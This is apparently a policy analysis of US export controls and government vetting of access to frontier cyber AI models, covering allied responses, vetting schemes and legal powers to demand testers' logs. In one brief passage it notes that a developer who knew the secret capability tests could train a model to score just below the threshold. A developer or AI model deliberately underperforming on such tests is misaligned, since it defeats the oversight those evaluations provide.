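Nationality is harder to check for business customers. Legion was an American company, so a check on the account holder would have cleared it and missed the Canadian developers behind the account. The order also counted companies incorporated abroad as foreign, so an American citizen working for the tester's firm in country B might have been eligible individually while the employer was not.

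The deadline caused some of the failure. With several weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have kept the models running for Americans who sent in documents. It did not reopen them on that basis in the next two weeks, and Reddie notes that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Still, few companies would build a citizenship check for a mass product if they expected to settle the dispute within days.

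The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees was the least sensible part of the order. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Commerce didn't exempt those employees until June 26, and much of the repair work was presumably done by then.

By exempting listed organizations, the government in effect trusted employers to supervise their foreign staff instead of barring them by nationality. From June 26, a Chinese citizen employed by a listed American company could use Mythos 5, while a British citizen at an unlisted bank in London could not. Commerce said it had evaluated "diversion risks" and found suitable safeguards in place. Anthropic places similar trust in approved firms when it lets them choose their own testers.

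Commerce also cleared the more dangerous model first. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it had a short list of known customers, while Fable 5 was open to the general public. Commerce evidently gave more weight to knowing who the users were than to the model's safeguards. That supports verified access for organizations, though Chatham House points out that the first to benefit, those on the June 26 list, were all American. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost the offer within days.

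Anthropic had lacked data on its users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer reports that the company later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect this data, presumably so that it could comply with the order. The change does not give Anthropic a way to verify nationality, and users could lie on a form. If Anthropic does gather reliable data, it would find another such order easier to obey, and governments might be quicker to issue one. Foreign customers could then lose access while Americans kept it, without the outcry from American users that helped make the June order damaging.

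The damage outside the United States may last longer than the ban. Lawfare described a loss of trust that will be hard to repair, and reported that the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The tester in country B may now see a weaker model that the US government cannot switch off as a sensible backup. Foreign defenders who switch to such a model also leave the monitoring that comes with verified access.

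Not everyone who had been promised Mythos 5 got it back when the license requirement was lifted. On June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, could have the model, even though no license was required by then.

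## Who decides which foreign users are trusted

Anthropic was still consulting officials about its foreign partners, which showed that officials had gained a say in who was admitted even without relying on export law. Their influence came partly from a voluntary program that President Trump had created on June 2, and partly from Commerce having just made an example of Anthropic.

### A voluntary order with a secret threshold

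The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed federal agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to select those partners, which get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

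The order doesn't define a trusted partner or mention allied governments. It directs officials to help certain defenders get AI tools, including covered models where appropriate. The defenders it names are state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The hospital in country C needs the same help as a hospital in rural Kansas, but the order doesn't make any American official responsible for helping the foreign hospital. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the US government, so an applicant who doesn't get access cannot use it to demand reasons or a review.

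Formally, a provider can ignore the program, because the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licensing system. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers still control when they release a model and the government has no veto.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that the US government might ask partners that join to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. A bank in Frankfurt, for example, might hesitate to tell American officials where its systems are weak, and its own regulator might object.

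### From GPT-5.6 to an unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, but instead gave the model to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the government had requested the limit and that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8 the administration cleared a broad launch.

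The headline of AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) is stronger than OpenAI's statement. OpenAI confirmed only that it had told officials who the partners were, not that it had let officials choose them.

In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was deciding which companies could have the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. That week the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. One unnamed source said Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of approving companies for access. Executive Order 14409 had called for a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning and repairs, but gave it no role in choosing customers.

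A White House official denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The two accounts could both be true, because officials can make a request without issuing a formal approval, and a company that has just watched Anthropic lose two products may treat the request as an order. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out that Commerce could still withdraw access whenever it chose. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank generally hostile to the administration, therefore calls the program "voluntary" in name only.

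CNBC's sources turned out to be only partly right. Their account left the future of Project Glasswing and Daybreak unclear, but both companies later opened new tiers of their own. Anthropic's Specialized Access is the only cyber tier for which either company says the government reviews applicants. The tester in country B, who needs only Red Team Access, would apparently still deal with Anthropic alone.

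The administration finished the detailed framework for its voluntary reviews in August. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) described it as "built behind closed doors". CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House still hadn't published it, and it was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

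The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership of the trusted partner program perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although companies hoping to join did not know how it worked.

Keeping the cyber tests secret is reasonable, because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't justify secrecy about who may apply, how long a decision takes, or whether a foreign company is eligible.

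On November 30, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) announced another access route for American public bodies, whose verified security teams could use Mythos 5.2 through GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud built for US government work.

### What foreign governments and firms received

Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on the day Trump signed the order. The company said it had worked with the US government for several weeks beforehand, and that each of the roughly 150 new organizations would have to meet its security requirements before getting Mythos Preview. It did not name the organizations' countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14, all from a single source who spoke to the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South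 Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. None is in Africa or Latin America, and India is the only one that is not rich.

The selection rule partly explains this. Anthropic looked for organizations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A power company in a country of five million people would struggle to meet that standard, even if an attack would black out the whole country. The company may still benefit indirectly, because many of the new partners maintain software that organizations worldwide use.

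In June the EU lost an offer of access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and had to start again. The terms of that offer were still under negotiation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes an agreement that would have covered Mythos 5. On July 1 a European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Neither side appears to have announced since then that ENISA has received access.

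The Commission also sent a delegation to Washington to arrange a regular dialogue on technology, including frontier models. Regnier said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", so the EU was not offering to soften its AI rules in exchange for access. In July the Commission published an action plan to improve its own ability to evaluate models and to create structured ways of getting secure access to them.

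Chatham House had counted some British bodies among those given or promised access, but it is unclear which of OpenAI's cyber models they have used. The dispute over testing is better documented. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has tested leading American models before their release, under voluntary agreements with the companies.

In late September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Politico's report of the request and notes that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. An administration official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies,"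 and that the policy applied to every new frontier model and was meant to secure US systems before partners received the models.

The request followed the sequence in Executive Order 14409, which puts the US government ahead of "other trusted partners". Under it, a close ally's safety testers were treated much like any company waiting for early access. But testers look for weaknesses the developer has missed, and keeping them out until after release can leave American users exposed to those weaknesses too.

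The policy changed within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on a Telegraph article, said that companies could again give the institute early access. The administration and the two companies did not immediately comment. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called this a big win for Britain and reported that the British government was preparing to call for international regulation. Permission that Washington can withdraw in September and restore in October is a weak basis for a testing program, even between friendly governments.

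Other allies tried to negotiate as a group. At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed access for "trusted partners" with Lutnick and other US representatives. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that a diplomat told Reuters the partners might be countries or companies. If Japan were the trusted partner, the Japanese government could decide which Japanese hospitals got the model, but if the partners were companies, the US government or Anthropic would decide.

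Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told the other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. The United Arab Emirates asked for a role in the process. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that strategic partners should take part so that countries apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Less is publicly known about Japan's and India's reactions. Organizations in both countries were reportedly among the June partners, and they may have kept Mythos Preview during the ban, since the order named only the two newer models.

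In August the interior and security ministers of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, committed to "enabling timely access to frontier models". Their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), describes this as part of closer collaboration with industry. The American request to hold back models from British testers came the following month.

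Some governments and firms are also preparing to manage without American models. RUSI reports that a group including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, and that Singapore's national AI program builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments intend to work with American technology where they can and build around it otherwise. Building a frontier model takes years and a lot of money, so a downloaded Chinese model is the more realistic substitute for most of these governments and firms.

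### What a three-month delay costs

Suppose a defender with access to a strong model halves its unpatched flaws every two months, and attackers get comparable tools six months after the first defenders do. When attackers get those tools, a defender admitted at the start will have 12.5% of its flaws left, while one admitted three months late will have about 35%.

The share of flaws left is 2^(−(T−d)/2), where T is the number of months before attackers catch up and d is the delay, in months, in admitting the defender. Each month of delay multiplies the remaining flaws by about 1.4. A three-month delay multiplies them by about 2.8 regardless of when attackers catch up, provided the defender is admitted first.

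| Delay in admission | Flaws left if attackers catch up after 4 months | Flaws left if attackers catch up after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 12.5% |
| 1 month | 35% | 18% |
| 3 months | 71% | 35% |
| 6 months | 100% | 100% |

The four-month column is closer to what happened with Mythos Preview, which the open-weight GLM-5.3 roughly matched after about four months. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* cites estimates that put Chinese models as little as three months behind American ones. If the lag is three months, a defender who waits three months for approval gets no head start.

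The extra flaws matter because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a hospital starts with 1,000 flaws and attackers have a 0.5% chance of using each one to break in. The chance of at least one break-in is 47% with 125 flaws left and 83% with 354 left. These numbers are invented, and real flaws differ enormously in how dangerous they are, but a late start can nearly double the risk even when most flaws get fixed.

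The example probably overstates the harm to an ordinary hospital. Hospitals buy most of their software, so when an American partner finds a flaw in a common program, the vendor can send the fix to country C as well. A delay most harms organizations with a lot of their own code, such as banks and telephone companies, and users of local software that no early partner uses.

A defender that fixes flaws slowly also loses less from a delay, because early access would have helped it less. If the hospital's two technicians need a year to halve its flaws, 71% of the flaws remain after six months with prompt admission, and 84% remain with admission three months late. Hiring two more technicians might help the hospital more than getting Mythos three months sooner.

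### Whether Washington should choose

Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* describes the administration's original strategy as a "window of opportunity" for American agencies and companies to make repairs. Each additional organization with access makes the ability more likely to leak and the window more likely to close early. This can happen easily, as it did when members of an online forum gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's login. Foreign organizations are also harder for American officials to inspect.

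The government also knows things that providers don't. For example, the NSA may have intercepted messages showing that a security firm in country B works for a hostile intelligence service, while Anthropic's staff would see only the firm's convincing paperwork. The NSA may be unable to tell Anthropic how it knows.

This is a strong argument for letting the government object to particular applicants, but a much weaker one for letting it choose who gets access, because the NSA's intelligence about spies is little use for judging which of 50 foreign water companies most needs help. The government could screen names against what it knows and return objections within a fixed time, and the provider could admit everyone else.

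Ferren, who used to work on cyber strategy at the US Defense Department, thinks the restrictions are too strict. He argues that defenders gain the advantage when as many of them as possible have the tools, even if some malicious users also get access. He adds that admitting allies serves American interests. American bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications, so a flaw in a Japanese utility can put American forces out of action.

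NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), dated June 22, warned that AI was speeding up attacks and called for swift action. On that day, the Commerce order still barred nationals of the other four Five Eyes countries from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

RUSI objects mainly to the American framework's secrecy. It accepts that governments have legitimate reasons to examine powerful models, and contrasts the framework with the EU's AI Act, whose published articles set out when the EU's AI Office can demand information or evaluate a model. American officials grant trusted-partner status on criteria that outsiders cannot see. RUSI also worries about what it calls capture. Early access is worth money, and each company negotiates with Washington alone, so officials can press one firm to change its terms without facing the rest of the industry.

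The Center for American Progress raises a domestic version of the same worry, that an administration could give early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened. A foreign government that was denied access would be even less able than the Democrats to find out why.

Allies also have some leverage. The German Marshall Fund notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry, and argues that no American export regime for advanced AI can work without them. Competition also reduces Washington's leverage. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, David Sacks, who had defended the June order a month earlier, called the release concerning and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race."

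### Ways to share the vetting

Nobody has yet built a system in which one country's approval gives an applicant access to another country's AI models. The proposals so far are mostly outlines, so the best way to test them is to consider what similar arrangements elsewhere would do for the tester in country B and the hospital in country C.

Under **mutual recognition**, a provider or government accepts checks that someone else has already made. In customs, the United States and the EU have recognized each other's trusted-trader programs since 2012, so a company vetted by one side generally faces fewer inspections on the other, although each side can still open any container. The two have also committed to pursuing a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity, which the German Marshall Fund suggests as the anchor for a transatlantic working group on frontier AI. Such agreements usually cover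 products and certificates, and vetting people would be a considerable extension.

Recognition would let an honest tester apply once instead of several times, but it would also let hostile applicants choose the office with the weakest checks. If one approval gave access to every program, all 20 hostile applicants in the earlier example could apply to the office with poor records, which admits four times as many of them. Participating countries could reduce this risk by recognizing only the facts a foreign office is well placed to establish, such as the tester's identity and employer, and leaving the choice of tier to the provider.

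The tester's home government could vouch for its applicants. Governments already do this for classified contracts, by confirming to one another that a company holds a security clearance. This suits the hospital in country C well, because the health ministry knows that the hospital is real, who runs it and which networks it owns, and can confirm this in a letter at almost no cost.

The same system would fail a researcher who has embarrassed the government by finding security flaws in its voting machines. It would also give governments a way to get their own hackers admitted. In 2021 three former US intelligence and military personnel settled US criminal charges over hacking they had done at a company in the United Arab Emirates for the benefit of the UAE government. The UAE is an American partner and now wants a say in AI access, so a rule that trusts every friendly state's nominees could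 admit people doing similar work. Vouching should therefore be one of several routes to access, and a state whose nominees misuse a model should lose some of its right to nominate.

AI companies could share a list of members whose access they have revoked. If Anthropic expels a firm for attacking a hospital, OpenAI needs to know before deciding whether to approve it. AI companies already exchange some technical evidence about fraudulent accounts, and members of the Australia Group tell each other about export refusals. A shared list could work within hours, much faster than a treaty, and companies wouldn't have to agree on whom to admit.

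Mistakes on a shared list would spread as fast as accurate entries. A tester whose login was stolen could lose access at every company using the list because one company recorded "misuse" instead of "stolen credential". Each entry would need a reason, an expiry date and a way to appeal that someone in country B could afford. Even an accurate list would miss a hostile firm that dissolved itself and registered again under a new name. The list would be most useful against stolen logins and well-known offenders, and of little use against a patient state.

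**Hosting in the user's country.** The Washington Examiner opinion article *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* proposes giving allies lasting access with clear rules for restrictions and, where appropriate, local deployment. With local deployment, an allied government would get something like its own GovCloud, with the model on servers inside its borders and local staff deciding who could log in.

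Hosting an American model on servers in country B would not necessarily give country B control over it, because an American company would still own the model, supply updates and have to obey American orders. Local hosting could strengthen Washington's legal position, because copying a model's parameters to country B is much more clearly an export than answering a prompt from abroad. It would also create another copy that could be stolen. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. That promise would do more to protect foreign users' access than local hosting would, provided that Microsoft keeps it and wins in court.

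Banking offers the most developed model for common international standards. In 1989 the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes standards against money laundering. FATF is not a treaty body and cannot fine anyone, but governments turn its recommendations into national law, examine one another's performance, and publicly list countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere are then more careful with money from those countries. A similar body for AI could define what a basic identity check includes, what records a provider needs before unlocking exploit writing, and how quickly the provider must act on a stolen login.

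RUSI accepts the usual objection that standards take too long. It suggests starting with a shared vocabulary and published criteria for what triggers a review and what a trusted designation requires, then adding formal standards later. The FATF's history supports this, since it issued its first forty recommendations within a year. Its mutual examinations take far longer, but without them a country can adopt a rule and never enforce it.

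Money-laundering rules have also worked badly in the areas where AI programs already struggle. To avoid penalties, banks have dropped whole groups of customers, including charities and money-transfer firms that serve poor countries, because checking each customer costs more than that customer brings in. An AI provider under similar pressure might stop accepting testers from country B. The rules also have not stopped much crime. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize less than 1% of criminal money.

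The hospital could plausibly qualify with a letter from its ministry and a security check by the provider, followed by a fixed period in which the US government could object. The tester could qualify with recognized professional credentials and a check against a shared revocation list, without government approval. The Five Eyes countries, or the EU and the United States, could try this with a few hundred organizations and publish how many applied, how long applicants waited, and how many were later expelled.

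None of these arrangements would guarantee that a foreign member kept its access if US policy changed. An agreement on vetting would therefore also need a promise about how access is withdrawn. For example, the US could promise a month's notice unless officials have evidence of continuing misuse, and a temporary exemption for defenders in the middle of repairs. The US government would lose some of its freedom to act fast, and in 2026 it showed no sign of wanting to give that up. In return, allies would have less reason to move their hospitals and power companies to models that the US can neither monitor nor switch off.

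## When a state demands the records

A tester who passes Anthropic's or OpenAI's checks leaves records with the company, and any government with power over the company can demand them. The records may help police catch an attacker, but they may also let an intelligence agency read about security flaws before anyone has fixed them.

### What a member leaves behind

The records include the application, which can contain test reports and client references. Anthropic also asks an in-house red team for the name of its leader, and a firm that wants to serve clients must name a security contact and the company officer who approves the service. Together with the passport images and selfies, these files amount to a directory of people who break into computers professionally, their employers, and some of their clients.

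Once a user is admitted, the records also include their prompts and the AI's answers. A penetration tester may paste in a client's source code, describe the client's network, and ask for an exploit. Until the client fixes the flaw, the log contains a way to break into its systems.

Ordinary chat logs can be sensitive, but a verified member's are more useful to an investigator or a spy. The provider has linked them to a checked name and employer, whereas an ordinary account might lead only to an anonymous email address. Because the program relaxes safeguards, the logs may also contain a working attack where an ordinary user's would contain a refusal. A foreign agency can also use the membership list to choose whom to watch, recruit or hack, even long after the flaws those attacks exploit are fixed.

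### What American law reaches

The Stored Communications Act, in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets different legal requirements for each kind of record. An agency can get a user's name, address, login times, network addresses and card number with a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval. For prompts and answers it generally needs a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The agency doesn't have to tell the user in either case. Before it has any court order, it can also send a letter requiring the provider to keep existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, which can stop the usual deletion after 30 days.

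A passport image isn't among the records the act lets an agency get by subpoena, so the agency would probably need a court order to get it from Anthropic. If the verification company Persona holds the image, the act may not apply, and an ordinary subpoena might be enough.

Congress wrote the act in 1986, and it doesn't mention AI. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that prompts and answers are "contents of electronic communications", since courts have long treated what people type into websites that way. The federal agent who sought the first known warrant to OpenAI also cited the act, though Pfefferkorn concedes the agent may have copied the language from an email warrant.

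Part of the act protects stored content only if the provider may not access it for purposes beyond storage and processing. A prosecutor could argue that a company running an access program falls outside that part if it reads prompts to catch misuse. No court appears to have ruled on this argument, and OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent for content anyway.

The constitutional position is also unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found that federal courts had apparently not yet decided whether users can expect privacy in their chatbot histories. The next month the Supreme Court held, in *Chatrie v. United States*, that police conducted a search when they obtained a user's location history from Google. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, think the reasoning helps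 chatbot users, because the Court refused to treat using a company's service as giving up privacy, but they warn that a ruling on location data can't settle whether chats are protected.

*Chatrie* might not protect the tester in country B. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents, and it has not decided how that ruling applies to a foreigner's data on an American server. The Stored Communications Act is a more reliable protection for the tester, because a federal appeals court held in 2011 that it covers foreign citizens' emails stored in the United States.

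A server's location matters less than it used to. Microsoft fought a US warrant for emails it kept in Dublin. The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled that dispute by requiring providers to produce whatever is in their "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has given intelligence agencies a broader power. They can require American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad, without a separate court order for each target or suspicion of a crime. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Targets never learn of the surveillance unless the government uses the material against them in a legal proceeding.

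Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain in force until their own expiry dates and that providers must still obey them. The surveillance court approved the current orders in March, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. A provider can contest an order in that court, but Yahoo did so during an earlier lapse in 2008 and lost, as the Brennan Center recounts.

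In late November Congress was still arguing over renewal. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want major reforms first, including a warrant requirement. The warrant civil society groups want would cover searches for Americans' communications, so it would not protect the tester in country B.

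A permanent lapse would help the tester more, because agencies would then generally need an individual order based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A tester at a private firm may know a great deal that interests the NSA without being either.

### British, European and Chinese powers

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act applies to companies, including foreign ones, that offer telecommunications services to people in Britain. A minister issues a warrant for content, a senior judge acting as a commissioner must approve it, and the company must keep it secret. The act defines these services broadly enough that it probably covers a hosted chatbot, but no public ruling confirms this.

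Since 2022, an agreement under the CLOUD Act has let British agencies send orders for data directly to American companies. The Act bars a partner government from targeting Americans or anyone in the United States, and from collecting data on behalf of a third government. The ban on targeting does not cover the tester in country B, so a British agency could demand the tester's prompts from an American provider without asking a court in either the United States or country B.

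In the EU, the e-Evidence Regulation has applied since August 18, 2026. It lets a judge in one member state order a provider's representative in another to hand over content within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The case must involve a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, or one of several listed crimes, including hacking. The regulation covers messaging and internet services, and other services for which storing users' data is a "defining component". A chat app that saves conversations probably qualifies, but an API that deletes them after 30 days may not.

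China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep secret what they learn about it. Chinese officials deny that it obliges companies to spy abroad. The Data Security Law requires organizations and citizens to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data, and bars them from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. Since OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve China, these laws matter mainly to multinationals with Chinese staff and to anyone who uses a model that a Chinese company hosts.

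| Power | Who must comply | Whose data it reaches | Whether the user learns of it | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act and CLOUD Act | Communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction | Users anywhere, if the provider controls the data | From the provider, unless a court forbids it | The provider asks a court to cancel or narrow the order |
| US section 702, existing orders only | US communications providers | Foreigners abroad, for foreign intelligence | Almost never | The provider goes to the surveillance court |
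| Britain's Investigatory Powers Act | Providers serving people in Britain | People in Britain and many abroad | Usually not | Anyone can complain to a special tribunal; providers can seek review of some notices |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Covered providers serving the EU | Users whose data matters to a criminal case | Yes, though authorities can delay | The provider can object that foreign law forbids disclosure; the user can go to court |
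| China's intelligence and data security laws | Organizations and citizens | Data they hold | No general right to know | Little prospect of independent review |
| China's vulnerability rules | Makers of software and network equipment in China | Flaws in their own products | Does not apply | No special procedure |

### A US warrant for a European tester's logs

Suppose country B is Portugal, the tester uses OpenAI, and the FBI suspects someone used the account to prepare a break-in at an American bank. A US judge grants a warrant for the prompts, and the FBI serves it on OpenAI in the United States.

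Under OpenAI's policy, its Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area, and agencies should address requests to whichever company serves the user. But the policy can't override a warrant, and if the American company has the logs or can retrieve them, the CLOUD Act requires it to produce them. The act covers data within a company's "control" but doesn't define the term, so the result could depend on how OpenAI has divided access between its two companies.

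European law can conflict with the warrant. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article still allows companies to send data abroad on the GDPR's other grounds. In guidelines finished in 2025, the European Data Protection Board advised companies that they need both a legal basis for the disclosure and a separate ground for the transfer, and that a foreign order alone provides neither. OpenAI could be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for a violation, or held in contempt of an American court for defying the warrant.

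The CLOUD Act has a procedure for such conflicts, but only for countries that have an agreement with the United States. If disclosure could break the law of one of these countries, and the user is neither American nor living in the United States, the provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change the order. Britain and Australia have agreements. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 but does not appear to have concluded it.

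OpenAI could still use the older argument that courts should respect foreign law. It would probably lose, because the Supreme Court held in 1987 that an American court can order disclosure even if foreign law bans it. The company would then most likely obey the warrant and argue in Europe that one of the GDPR's exceptions applied. No European regulator appears to have fined a company for obeying a US criminal warrant, so it is unclear how well that argument would work.

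A tester in London would have the opposite problem. The special procedure is available for Britain, but Britain dropped Article 48 from its version of the GDPR, so the provider would have less of a conflict to show the court.

OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids notice. If the court adds a gag order, the tester can't object. Only OpenAI can then contest the warrant, and it has many other reasons to stay on good terms with the US government.

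### A flaw found in Munich and reported in Beijing

The second conflict concerns a security flaw. Suppose a multinational's red team in Munich uses an American AI model to examine one of the company's routers and finds a way to take it over remotely. The company's Chinese subsidiary sells the same router.

Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require the provider of a network product to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The deadline applies however the company found the flaw, so the ban on using the model in China makes no difference. If staff in Munich send the details to engineers in Shanghai to work on the repair, the two days have plainly begun. They may have begun earlier if officials treat the whole group as one company, a question the rules do not settle.

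The ministry can use such reports to coordinate repairs, and Chinese hospitals that own the router need protection as much as German ones. However, researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with bodies tied to China's Ministry of State Security. So by filing a report, the company could give an intelligence agency a working way into its customers' networks before a fix exists.

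Keeping the flaw from the Chinese staff until the repair is ready would reduce that risk. It would also slow the repair if those staff maintain the code, and Chinese officials might treat it as evasion. In 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because one of the company's engineers had found the Log4j flaw and told the foundation that maintained the software before telling the ministry. The case for punishment was weaker there, since Log4j wasn't Alibaba's product.

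American export law has an exemption for sharing security flaws, but regulators could dispute whether it covers a report to a Chinese ministry. Attaching a working exploit would be riskier because the law also limits sending security tools to government users. It is unclear whether the law covers an exploit that a model in Virginia wrote for a German company.

If the staff in Shanghai instead found a flaw in another company's product, they couldn't warn their own colleagues in Munich, because the Chinese rules forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with foreigners other than the product's provider.

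Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The requirement excludes flaws that nobody is known to be exploiting, so officials collect far fewer secret flaws that their own hackers could use.

### What governments have asked for

The companies' own figures show a rapid rise from a very low level.

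| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 2026 requests totaling 794, compared with 71 in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of the 75 content cases, covering 84 accounts. Anthropic provided data in both of its content cases and in seven of the 20 others. It also received seven requests to preserve records, covering 29 accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic's website still listed no report for that year.

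Neither company separates verified members from everyone else in these figures, so a hundredfold rise in demands for penetration testers' logs could go unnoticed in the totals. Secret demands are even harder to see, because American law lets companies report national security requests only in broad bands. OpenAI reported 0–249 for late 2025, and Anthropic, which reports with a year's delay, gave 0–99 for 2024, so either company may have received none.

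The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT records came in September 2025. Investigators in Maine were trying to identify the administrator of websites for child abuse material. The administrator had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, so the investigators asked OpenAI to find the account from that prompt and the answer. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) considers this warrant properly narrow but warns about "reverse prompt warrants" that would identify everyone who asked about some subject.

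Such a warrant could do particular damage in an access program. Police investigating an attack on a brand of firewall might ask for every account that had requested an exploit for it. A search of ordinary users' records might return mostly refusals to people with throwaway email addresses, but a search of Red Team Access records would return the vetted firms that test that firewall professionally, along with their working exploits.

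Other demands have targeted known suspects. The FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. In June 2026 a Manhattan judge refused to cancel a warrant to OpenAI for the chats of Kim, a securities fraud defendant. Police don't always need to go through the provider. They found the fraud suspect Heppner's conversations with Claude among materials they seized from his home. Akin's *Court Finds AI Platform Communications Not Protected by Privilege* (2026) reports that the court did not treat those conversations as confidential legal communications.

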